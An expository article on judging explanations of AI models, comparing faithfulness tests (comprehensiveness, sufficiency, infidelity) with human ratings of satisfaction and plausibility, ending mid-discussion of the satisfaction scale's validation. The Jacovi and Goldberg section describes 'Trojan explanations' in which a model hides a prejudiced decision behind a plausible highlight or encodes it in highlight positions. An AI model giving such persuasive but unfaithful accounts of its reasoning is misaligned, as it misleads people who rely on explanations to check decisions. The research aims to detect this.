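# Judging Explanations of AI Models: Stakeholder Satisfaction and Faithfulness

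## What explanations are and how they are judged

An explanation of a machine-learning model is anything offered to a person as an account of why the model gave a particular output. Much of the literature uses "interpretation" for the same thing. People need explanations because developers train these models instead of writing them as a list of instructions. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit a body of example data, and even the developers can learn little from reading those parameters about why the model turned down a loan application or flagged a scan. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to provide these explanations.

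People can judge an explanation by whether it works for its audience or by whether it is true of the model. A doctor may find an explanation entirely reasonable even though the model reached its output in some other way, or may find a true explanation absurd.

### Forms of explanation

Many explanations score the importance of each part of the input, such as a word in a text or a measurement in a patient's record, and highlight the parts with the highest scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to obtain these scores. Some methods delete or mask one word at a time and record how the output changes. Others compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's numerical representation. LIME, a popular method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a much simpler model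 to the results. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.

A rule list or decision tree is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. It uses rules that a reader can follow by hand, such as "if the applicant missed more than two payments, refuse". Explanation by example shows training cases similar to the one being explained, sometimes with the most similar case that had the opposite outcome.

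Written reasons are the most flexible form because they can include information that is not in the input. Some systems make a prediction and then explain it, while others write the explanation first and predict from it. Language models also produce chains of thought, which are step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it answered as it did.

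### Who wants an explanation, and what for

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in an explanation. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) reviews the groups that call for explanations and what each hopes to gain. Later authors take five classes of stakeholder from it: users, developers, deployers, regulators and the people a decision affects.

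*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the five classes to a system under development for an intensive care unit. The system predicts how much longer a patient will need intensive care, and coordinators consult it when the unit is full to decide whom to move to another ward. Its developers want reliability and good performance. The hospital's management, which deploys the system, wants clinicians to accept it and wants to comply with the law. The users are clinicians, most of whom know little about machine learning. They need explanations that let them question a prediction, so that they follow the system when it is right and rely on their own judgement when it is wrong. The dangerous error is predicting a short stay for a patient who is very sick. Patients don't use the system but want correct and fair decisions, and regulators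 want compliance.

The clinicians' screen shows a heat map of the five measurements that most influenced the prediction over the preceding hours. A patient worried about fairness would probably learn little from it. The law does not necessarily meet that patient's needs either. Hummel and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act places its duties mainly on the providers and deployers of AI systems and leaves them to look after users and patients. Because the Act lets some providers assess their own systems, a developer can end up in the regulator's role.

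According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors need formality and accountability from explanations, which may conflict with the simplicity that end users look for, the trust that managers hope to build and the efficiency that developers prize. American credit law is an example of what regulators need. A lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons, and those reasons must describe the factors it actually considered, so a notice that satisfies the applicant but misstates those factors would not comply.

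In practice, the main audience for explanations has often been the people who build the models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations, applying them to debug and audit models before release. For generative AI, there is still little evidence on who needs what. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports a lack of systematic comparisons of developers, end users and policymakers.

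The five classes are also roles, and one person can hold several. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had experience in more than one role. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got. Interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and some needed to understand it well enough to explain it to somebody else. The group was small and unusually expert, so these proportions can't be assumed to hold for the public.

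### Faithfulness, satisfaction, plausibility and persuasiveness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. It does not depend on how people react to the explanation.

The other three terms concern people. Satisfaction is how much users feel an explanation has helped them understand the system. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Persuasiveness is how strongly an explanation leads a person to accept an output or trust a model. A clinician might agree that it is sensible for the hospital system to consider heart rate (plausible), still feel that they don't understand how the system works (unsatisfying), and keep the patient in intensive care despite the system's output (unpersuasive).

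Researchers use these three words loosely. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and they mention that some writers call the same criterion "persuasiveness". Sun's definition of plausibility covers explanations that appear understandable, coherent and convincing, so it includes part of all three ideas. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) classify satisfaction and trust as subjective factors, in contrast to computed measures such as fidelity. A result about "plausibility" may therefore be based on a rating of clarity in one paper and on a count of the words that both the explanation and human readers marked in another.

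Terms for faithfulness are also used inconsistently. Some authors write "fidelity" when they mean faithfulness, but the word is more useful for the narrower measure of how often a simplified model used as an explanation gives the same outputs as the original. If a rule list agrees with a film-review classifier on 98 reviews out of 100, its fidelity is 98%. High fidelity does not establish that the two reach their outputs in the same way. Suppose the classifier responds to a director's name, and reviewers of that director's films nearly always write "superb". A rule that looks for "superb" could then reach 98% fidelity while identifying the wrong word.

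### Testing faithfulness without asking for opinions

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself. For example, an explanation that highlights certain words implies that those words mattered, so a researcher can remove them and run the model again to see whether its output changes.

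DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, turned this idea into a measure named comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = (score on the full input) − (score with the highlighted words removed)

The score is the model's probability for its original output. A large drop after removing the highlighted words indicates that they influenced the prediction. A drop near zero suggests that they did not, and a negative drop means that the probability rose without them, which would be strange if they were the reason for the output.

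In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "Orlov's new film has superb acting" a positive score of 0.92. Explanation A highlights "superb" and "film". Deleting both words lowers the score to 0.90, so A's comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. Explanation B highlights only "Orlov's". Deleting that word lowers the score to 0.40, so B's comprehensiveness is 0.52. Explanation A looks right but is unfaithful, while B is faithful despite looking odd. A director's name is no reason to call a review positive, but the classifier has apparently learned that reviews of Orlov's films tend to be favourable.

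Explanation D highlights "new", and deleting that word leaves the score at 0.91. An explanation that is both plausible and faithful is harder to find for this classifier, because its main reason is an odd one. Explanation C is therefore for a second classifier, which also gives the review a score of 0.92 but drops to 0.35 when "superb" is deleted.

| | Looks reasonable | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
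| **Faithful** | C: "superb", second classifier (0.57) | B: "Orlov's" (0.52) |
| **Unfaithful** | A: "superb", "film" (0.02) | D: "new" (0.01) |

Explanation B is faithful, but it reveals a problem with the classifier. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a study of image models that can exploit shortcuts in their training data, similarly notes that a better score on this kind of test indicates that the explanation captures the model's current decision process, but does not establish that the model relies on the evidence its designers intended.

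No fixed value separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. DeYoung and colleagues also scored randomly picked words for comparison. Because highlighting methods rank all the words instead of choosing a few, the team removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the drops. For a classifier of film reviews, LIME's ranking scored 0.187, a gradient method's 0.142 and a random ranking 0.058. Since deleting random words also causes a drop, a score means little without that baseline.

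Sufficiency is the counterpart of comprehensiveness. The researcher keeps the highlighted words and throws the rest away:

sufficiency = (score on the full input) − (score on the highlighted words alone)

Lower sufficiency scores are better. If "Orlov's" alone gets 0.88 from the first classifier, B's sufficiency is 0.04, and the name is enough to produce the prediction. If "superb" and "film" alone get 0.42, A's sufficiency is 0.50. Both measures are still used. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations, uses them and treats a high sufficiency score as a sign that an explanation may be unfaithful.

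Deletion has weaknesses. "Orlov's" is not a review, and a model trained on whole sentences may react to the broken text as well as to the missing words. Sun lists this problem among the limits of such tests, along with the loss of useful context. Deletion can also understate the importance of redundant words. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and either would be enough, deleting one changes almost nothing, although the model uses both. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using highlights as explanations assumes that parts of the input contribute independently, which is not true of two words that can replace each other.

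Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict what the model will do, rather than what they think of the explanation. In the simplest version, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, participants see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output without access to the model. This test suits written reasons, which aren't part of the input and so can't be deleted from it.

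How well an explanation does depends heavily on the task. If people are asked about the original Orlov review, those who see "superb" highlighted will guess "positive" and be right, so the unfaithful explanation A does well. A changed input is a better test. If the review now reads "dreadful acting", readers of A would expect the score to fall sharply, while readers of B would expect it to stay high. Running the classifier on the changed review shows which prediction is right.

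### Why the tests disagree

Like plausibility, faithfulness is an inexact criterion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of highlighting methods, lists several ways of measuring it that are not equivalent. One checks whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a neutral baseline. Some methods pass this test trivially because they are built to guarantee that sum.

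Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They compared comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, which treats a feature's importance as a prediction of how much the model's score will fall when that feature is removed. An importance of 12, for example, means the score should fall by 12. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions. Their example is a model with four input features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Each of three explanations ranks a different pair of features highest.

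| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, and the explanation in the top row predicts these drops perfectly. But it ranks last on the other two criteria, because the score is only 1 out of 20 with features 1 and 2 alone and is still 6 without them. Shanklin and colleagues built the model to produce this result, so it shows that such reversals can happen, not how often they do. Even so, a claim that one explanation is more faithful than another is incomplete without the criterion used to compare them.

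Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the criteria as imperfect measures of a single quantity and look for the most accurate one. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so checking it requires a definite claim, but a set of highlighted words can be read as more than one claim. It may mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency tests. In their view, the purpose of the explanation has to determine which claim to check. Their argument covers highlighted inputs and importance scores, and they leave open whether it applies to other forms of explanation.

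They apply the idea to credit refusals, using a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons on a refusal notice. The procedure uses a Shapley method to divide responsibility for a low rating among the applicant's circumstances, then reports the largest shares. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have removed the full 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

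Ranking reasons by how much correcting each one alone would change the outcome does not always work. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two circumstances is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither any weight.

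## Should explanations be judged by how convincing they are?

Faithfulness is hard to test, and different tests can give conflicting results. It would be simpler to show people several explanations and keep the ones they find most convincing. The theoretical objections to this mostly concern plausibility, although in them the word often covers persuasiveness too.

### What human ratings reward

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is meant to represent the model as accurately as possible. A persuasive explanation is also tailored to its readers, including their preferences and habits of thought. When people rate explanations, their scores reflect both how accurately an explanation represents the model and how well it suits them.

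Herman predicted that if researchers keep selecting the methods that people rate highly, those methods will overfit to human bias, much as a model can overfit to quirks in its training data. If raters like explanations with a single cause, for example, the selected methods will tend to give a single cause, even for models that combine dozens. Herman expected publication bias to make this worse, since methods with appealing explanations are more likely to be published. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. Her article is a position paper without experiments, and she withdrew it in 2019 because she was unhappy with how she had written and presented the ideas. Later authors still took up the distinction.

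She also suggested expressing the influence of readers' expectations as a separate term, which she named user conviction:

user conviction = C × (user's expectation − explanation)²

The constant C sets how much the user's expectation counts. Herman gives only this term. The calculation below goes beyond her paper by adding the term to a squared fidelity loss, which measures how far the explanation's output is from the model's:

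total loss = (model's output − explanation)² + C × (user's expectation − explanation)²

Suppose a model puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.8, a loan officer expects 0.2, and C is 0.5. The explanation is a simpler model that is supposed to reproduce the original's output. If it gives 0.8, its fidelity loss is zero, but the conviction term adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. If it gives 0.6, the total is only 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero confirms that 0.6 is the best possible value:

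(0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.6

The best-scoring explanation is therefore wrong by 0.2, in the direction of what the officer already believed. In general, the error is the gap between the user's expectation and the model's output, multiplied by C/(1 + C). Here the gap is 0.6 and the multiplier is a third. An officer who had expected 0.8 would get an accurate explanation, while the people most mistaken about the model get the most distorted ones. A designer who writes the term down can set C to zero, but in an ordinary rating study, expectations affect the scores by an amount that nobody has chosen or measured.

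Explanation methods are commonly selected for their plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, which made it the most popular of the review's twelve criteria. The paper also cites a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners in which 32% chose a method for its plausibility.

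### Why people's judgements can't test faithfulness

Under Herman's argument, ratings might still contain some information about faithfulness along with the bias. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, which implies that ratings measure plausibility alone. Comparing explanations with reasons that people wrote in advance has the same flaw, because those reasons describe how a person would have reached the right answer, and a faithful explanation of a model's mistake ought to look different.

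Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can see what influences a model, using step-by-step solutions to simple maths problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, two language models. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each time choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time. Neither familiarity with AI nor time spent on a question made a detectable difference.

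This supports Jacovi and Goldberg, though people did worse on Qwen-3's text (21%) than on DeepSeek-R1's (38%). The study also defines influence narrowly, by the effect of deleting a sentence. In one question, the later sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres, and the correct answer is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Another of the four choices states the distance, but deleting that sentence changes nothing, presumably because the model can still see the distance in the original problem. Someone who chose it may have had a reasonable idea of where the figure came from and still have been wrong about the effect of deleting the sentence.

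Like ratings, the performance of people who use the explanations can't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show why. It produces a heat map, which colours each word by its supposed importance. The heat map marks random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when the model is right, and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the model's output when it is right.

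Suppose, for example, that the model is right in 80 cases out of 100, and users working alone are right 70% of the time. If they accept the model's output whenever they see content words and otherwise decide for themselves, they get the 80 cases right plus 14 of the remaining 20. The heat map raises their accuracy to 94% by signaling when the model is likely to be wrong, even though it gives no true information about which words the model used.

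A real designer could build this system only by knowing when the model was wrong, and Jacovi and Goldberg call the case extreme. But they argue more generally that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Better performance may be all that some users want. However, they also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning. Because the explanation itself has legal consequences, they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

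### How much faithfulness is enough

Separating the two criteria does not make faithfulness easy to achieve. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation and therefore loses information about the model's reasoning. The explanation must differ from the reasoning on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for such an input will eventually find one. They complain that researchers kept finding these counterexamples and declaring one method after another unfaithful. Every method fails by that standard, so it can't help someone choose between them.

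Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness in two ways. Researchers could grade a method by model and task, since it might be good enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They could also grade it by region of the input space, so that a user could rely on the explanation of one decision even if the method fails on other inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg left how to measure these grades to future work. In 2026, Sun still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because conclusions from the available tests can vary across tasks and models.

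Researchers can accept degrees of faithfulness without accepting the compromise of 0.6 in the loan example. A simplified explanation may contain errors that surprise its reader, whereas adjusting an explanation towards the reader's expectations introduces the errors that the reader is least likely to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness without considering how convincing the explanation is.

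### The case against aiming for plausibility

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also argues against aiming for explanations that are plausible as well as faithful. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame and persuading. Persuasion is a goal of the person giving the explanation, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision and may want to find out if it was wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a mismatch of incentives, and say that when a model errs, it makes a difference like that between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie.

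In their example, a selector picks out words from a text, and a predictor makes a decision from those words alone. The text is a review of a film about the history of Iran, and the reviewer was disappointed only that the film was so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. But it was also trained to highlight the words that people would highlight, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the predictor calls the review negative. A reader would think this was an understandable error, when it actually came from a prejudice about Iran.

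This highlight is faithful by the usual standard, because "disappointed" is the only word the predictor saw. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that this standard is incomplete. A selector could even encode its decision in the position of the highlights, so that the words hardly mattered. They call such cases Trojan explanations. To test whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier to recover a system's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. On news stories with four possible topics, it succeeded 35% to 42% of the time for three kinds of system, compared with 25% by guessing. On one set of film reviews, it succeeded 54% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They acknowledge that this shows only that the positions carried information about the decision, not that the predictors used it.

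Their solution is to require aligned faithfulness, which means that an explanation is accurate and conveys its information in the way people naturally assume it does. They propose a system that first decides from the full text, then selects a highlight, and finally checks that the highlight alone leads to the same decision. A reader can safely take this highlight as evidence for the decision, though not as all of the evidence. This standard takes into account how readers understand an explanation without requiring their agreement.

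Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility is a bad criterion even for explanations that are already reasonably faithful. In their view, people can understand a model without plausible explanations. For example, an image classifier might recognise a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heat map over the flower would confuse readers, because they can't tell what the model found there. If a line of text names the flower as the important feature, they understand immediately. The explanation is still implausible, since a flower is not part of a bee, but it exposes a shortcut that the developers would want to know about.

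They also argue from a causal diagram that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is fixed. This result is weaker than it sounds, because if a group of models mostly relies on the same features as people do, plausible explanations of those models could still be faithful more often than implausible ones. The diagram does not show how often this happens.

Their most precise argument concerns people who make decisions with AI. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person and a model together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. The setup is simple: the user either accepts the model's output or makes an independent decision, and more plausible explanations make acceptance more likely. If acceptance is unrelated to correctness, then

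team accuracy = p × (model's accuracy) + (1 − p) × (user's accuracy)

where p is the proportion of outputs that the user accepts. A weighted average of two numbers can't be higher than both. With the model at 80%, the user at 70% and p at 0.6, the team reaches 76%. More convincing explanations raise p, but even at p = 1 the team only reaches 80%, and the user might as well not be there.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the team can do better, which require users to accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Suppose the same user accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. In 100 cases, the user accepts 72 correct outputs and 8 wrong ones, decides the other 20 cases alone and gets 14 of those right, for a total of 86 correct decisions. The calculation assumes that users are equally accurate on every case, but cases that are hard for a model may be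 hard for people too. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that real users don't simply accept or reject an output.

By this measure, the heat map of random words would be ideal, since its users accept every correct output and no wrong ones. Team accuracy therefore can't replace faithfulness, which Jin and colleagues treat as a minimum requirement for deploying explanations.

Their data are less conclusive than their theorems. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans with the help of a model's prediction and a heat map. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely each heat map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. Jin and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that plausibility leads doctors to accept predictions, and the relationship remained after they adjusted for the difficulty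 of each scan. But doctors who already disagreed with a prediction may have rated its heat map low for that reason.

Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans. The methods with the highest average plausibility more often produced misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. The correlation was strong but partly expected, since a method that makes every explanation look more plausible will do the same for explanations of errors. The methods also differed in faithfulness, but the same tendency appeared among the five most faithful, which are too few for a statistical test.

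Jin and colleagues still see a limited use for plausibility, which is to check whether a method's explanations look better when the model is right than when it is wrong. For the 16 methods, the correlation between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Jin and colleagues compare a good explanation to a statistical test, because both should help users check a hypothesis, such as that a prediction is safe to accept, without favouring either answer.

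### Faithful explanations that nobody can use

The opposing view is that it makes little sense to evaluate an explanation without considering its audience. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) argues that no statement is an explanation in itself, because explaining is an interaction with a particular person. Whether a statement succeeds depends on that person's needs, knowledge and goals. For example, somebody who asks how to avoid a system's failures needs a different explanation from somebody who asks why it made a particular decision. The paper also proposes a questionnaire on whether users feel that they understand the system.

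A printout of every parameter in a model would be accurate but useless to almost everyone. Less extreme explanations can have a similar problem. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a study of systems that identify fake reviews. Participants repeatedly called written narratives coherent and human-like, and found highlighted words opaque and seemingly arbitrary. These comments show which explanations people could follow, but they don't establish that the narratives described the model accurately. The paper warns against both faithful explanations that no one can use and friendly stories with little connection to what the model did.

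Some frameworks therefore require both properties. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, which is mainly about software for schools, Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue that a useful explanation must meet minimum levels of both faithfulness and intelligibility, so a very clear explanation can't make up for being false. They make plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility because people struggle to make sense of something that conflicts with their intuitions. For example, they consider it nonsensical to explain that a student seems disengaged because they did well on a problem.

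The bee on the flower is a counterexample to that last step. Pinto and Paquette's own account also counts against it, because they say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model, such as overfitting. A teacher would have to understand the explanation to use it as evidence. An explanation may have to be intelligible to be useful, but this suggests that it does not have to be plausible.

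Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, also want both criteria but insist only on faithfulness, calling plausibility important "yet not indispensable". Their framework divides an explanation into evidence, which comes from the model, and an interpretation, which gives that evidence a meaning. Attention weights, for example, are numbers that some language models use to combine information from different words. Rizzo and colleagues report that research has disproved the natural interpretation that a large weight is a sign that its word was important to the output. A reader can thus start from accurate evidence and arrive at a false explanation. Researchers have also proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead.

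### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "plausibility", which can mean that a reader can follow an explanation or that the reader finds its content reasonable. Defenders of human-centred evaluation mostly want explanations that people can follow, while critics mostly object to rewarding explanations for matching what people already think. The first film-review classifier gave a higher score because of the word "Orlov's", the director's name. A reader can easily follow that explanation but would still find "superb" a more reasonable one, so choosing explanations by plausibility ratings would favour the wrong word. Pinto and Paquette similarly think that machine learning and human-computer interaction researchers sometimes talk past each other, because the first group has engineers in mind and the second has end users.

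Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy an explanation may lose to suit its audience. Pinto and Paquette note that some accept approximate explanations if they give a particular user enough understanding for a particular task, while others consider them misleading. Pinto and Paquette themselves want high faithfulness, though not perfection. Measuring faithfulness by degree makes the question answerable in principle, but nobody has established a general threshold for how much is enough.

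The sides also disagree about whether experiments with people can provide evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out both ratings and users' performance on their own tasks. Simulatability tests are different because people predict the model's outputs, and their answers are checked against the model rather than human opinion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it improves an observer's predictions of the model's outputs on similar inputs. The heat map of random words would fail this test because it does not help an observer predict what would happen if a word changed. Pinto and Paquette also use prediction tasks to measure faithfulness and intelligibility together. However, if participants do badly, researchers cannot tell from the result whether the explanation was false or just hard to follow. Even when participants do well, they can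 have learned to predict outputs without learning how the model produces them.

The American rules on credit refusals aim for explanations that are accurate and understandable, but they don't require applicants to agree. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. A lender who could give any convincing reason could hide a discriminatory one. Lawmakers also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so they could improve their applications or correct errors. An applicant who learns that late payments led to the refusal has received the explanation the law intends, even if they still think the decision is unreasonable.

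## Asking stakeholders whether an explanation satisfies them

Researchers usually find out whether an explanation satisfies people by asking them. Participants use a system, read its explanations and rate how far they agree with a list of statements. This method works for any form of explanation, from a heat map to a paragraph of text, and it records whether readers feel they understand the system, which tests on the model can't do. The value of the ratings depends on the statements and on how well researchers have checked that those statements measure satisfaction.

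### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* in 2018, and researchers still use it. Users rate eight statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), so the total ranges from 8 to 40. The table shows paraphrased versions of the statements, with ratings from two invented clinicians who have used the system that predicts how long intensive care patients will stay.

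| Statement about the explanation | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| From it, I understand how the system works | 5 | 2 |
| It is satisfying | 5 | 3 |
| It has enough detail | 4 | 3 |
| It seems complete | 4 | 2 |
| It tells me how to use the system | 4 | 4 |
| It is useful for my goals | 3 | 4 |
| It shows me how accurate the system is | 2 | 5 |
| It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | 1 | 5 |
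| **Total** | **28** | **28** |

The two clinicians have the same total but very different opinions. Clinician A feels well informed about how the system works but has no idea when to doubt it. Clinician B has the opposite experience and is probably less likely to follow a wrong prediction. A study that reports only totals or averages would treat the two as equally satisfied.

Two of the statements mention accuracy and trust, but they refer to the system's accuracy and to trust in the system, not in the explanation. Someone can agree that an explanation shows how accurate the system is even if the explanation misdescribes how the system works. None of the eight statements is about whether the explanation is true of the model, and adding one would not help much, since users have no way of knowing.

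For example, the unfaithful explanation of the invented film-review classifier highlights "superb" and "film". A user who saw only this explanation could honestly give it 5 on understanding, detail and completeness.

### The Goodness Checklist

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote an Explanation Goodness Checklist, whose seven yes-or-no questions cover the same subjects as the scale, except for usefulness to the user's goals. Users fill in the scale after they have worked with the system. Researchers or domain experts who did not build the system fill in the checklist, and they judge the explanation without reference to a particular user or situation. An explanation can therefore pass the checklist and still fail to satisfy its users. For example, experts might approve a clear, detailed account of how the intensive care system works in general, while a clinician wants to know why it predicts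 that a particular patient will leave tomorrow.

Independent judges, unlike users, could in principle compare the explanation with the model, and the literature on good explanations gives them a reason to. In slides from a talk, Hoffman (2019) put "Veridicality or Fidelity" first among the criteria for a good explanation and left it out of a separate list of what users judge. An online guide, XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, likewise includes accuracy about the thing being explained among the marks of a good explanation, but none of its seven questions covers it. The nearest one is about how accurate or reliable the software is, so an unfaithful explanation could get a yes on all seven.

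The guide also notes that data on the checklist's reliability would be valuable. Without such data, it is unclear whether two judges would give the same answers about the same explanation.

### From satisfaction to performance

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, meaning an accurate understanding of the system, which then leads them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. They recommend measuring satisfaction, mental models, trust and performance separately. A developer who measures only satisfaction is assuming that the others follow from it, but in some experiments, equally satisfying explanations left people with different levels of understanding.

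Trust is awkward to measure in this scheme, because the hypothesis concerns appropriate trust and most questionnaires measure how much trust people have. The trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend includes a statement that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. If the model is right in 80 cases out of 100, a user who strongly agrees is mistaken but still gets a higher trust score. To tell whether trust is appropriate, researchers have to compare it with how often the model is right. Hoffman and colleagues did not test this scale on new participants, but inferred that it was reliable because it resembled older trust scales.

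The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), appeared in February 2023. It covers the same six subjects (goodness, satisfaction, mental models, curiosity, trust and joint performance) and presents the scales for other researchers to use.

### How strong is the validation?

The 2018 paper reports checks of whether specialists thought the statements in the satisfaction scale belonged there and whether people gave higher ratings to better explanations.

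Hoffman and colleagues had specialists check nine draft statements at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Thirty-five people marked each statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Most were computer scientists, engineers, researchers or research managers, while three were psychologists and one was a test pilot. The people who decided what counts as satisfaction were therefore mainly people who build explanations, not the clinicians, loan officers or patients who receive them.

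The team summarised the answers with a content validity ratio, a standard statistic introduced by the psychologist Charles Lawshe in 1975:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of raters and n is the number who endorse the statement. The ratio is 1 if everyone endorses it, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. Hoffman and colleagues report average ratios for four groups of raters, ranging from 0.43 to 0.60. Two of the groups, both at 0.43, fell below 0.50, which they cite as the usual minimum. They argue that the results still show reasonably high agreement for such a large sample. This argument has some merit, because the required ratio falls as the number of raters grows.

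A bigger problem is that Hoffman and colleagues counted raters who called a statement useful as well as those who called it necessary. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (Attanasio and Mortezapour, 2025) describes Lawshe's method as counting only the second group. Suppose that 20 of 35 raters think a statement necessary, 10 think it useful and 5 think it unnecessary. Lawshe's count gives a ratio of (20 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.14, while the broader count gives (30 − 17.5) / 17.5 = 0.71. The reported ratios are therefore higher than Lawshe's would have been, and comparing them with his threshold makes the scale look better than it should.

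Many raters were confused by the statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details, for which agreement meant dissatisfaction. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it, leaving eight statements for which agreement counts as satisfaction. This made the scale clearer, but it also made it harder for researchers to notice people who tend to agree with any statement they are given. On the final scale, someone who strongly agrees with every statement gets the maximum score of 40.

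Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to the different statements rise and fall together. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which is at most 1, and they tend to accept values above 0.7. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 and an average correlation between statements of 0.71. These figures don't fit together well. For eight statements with similar spreads of answers, alpha should be about

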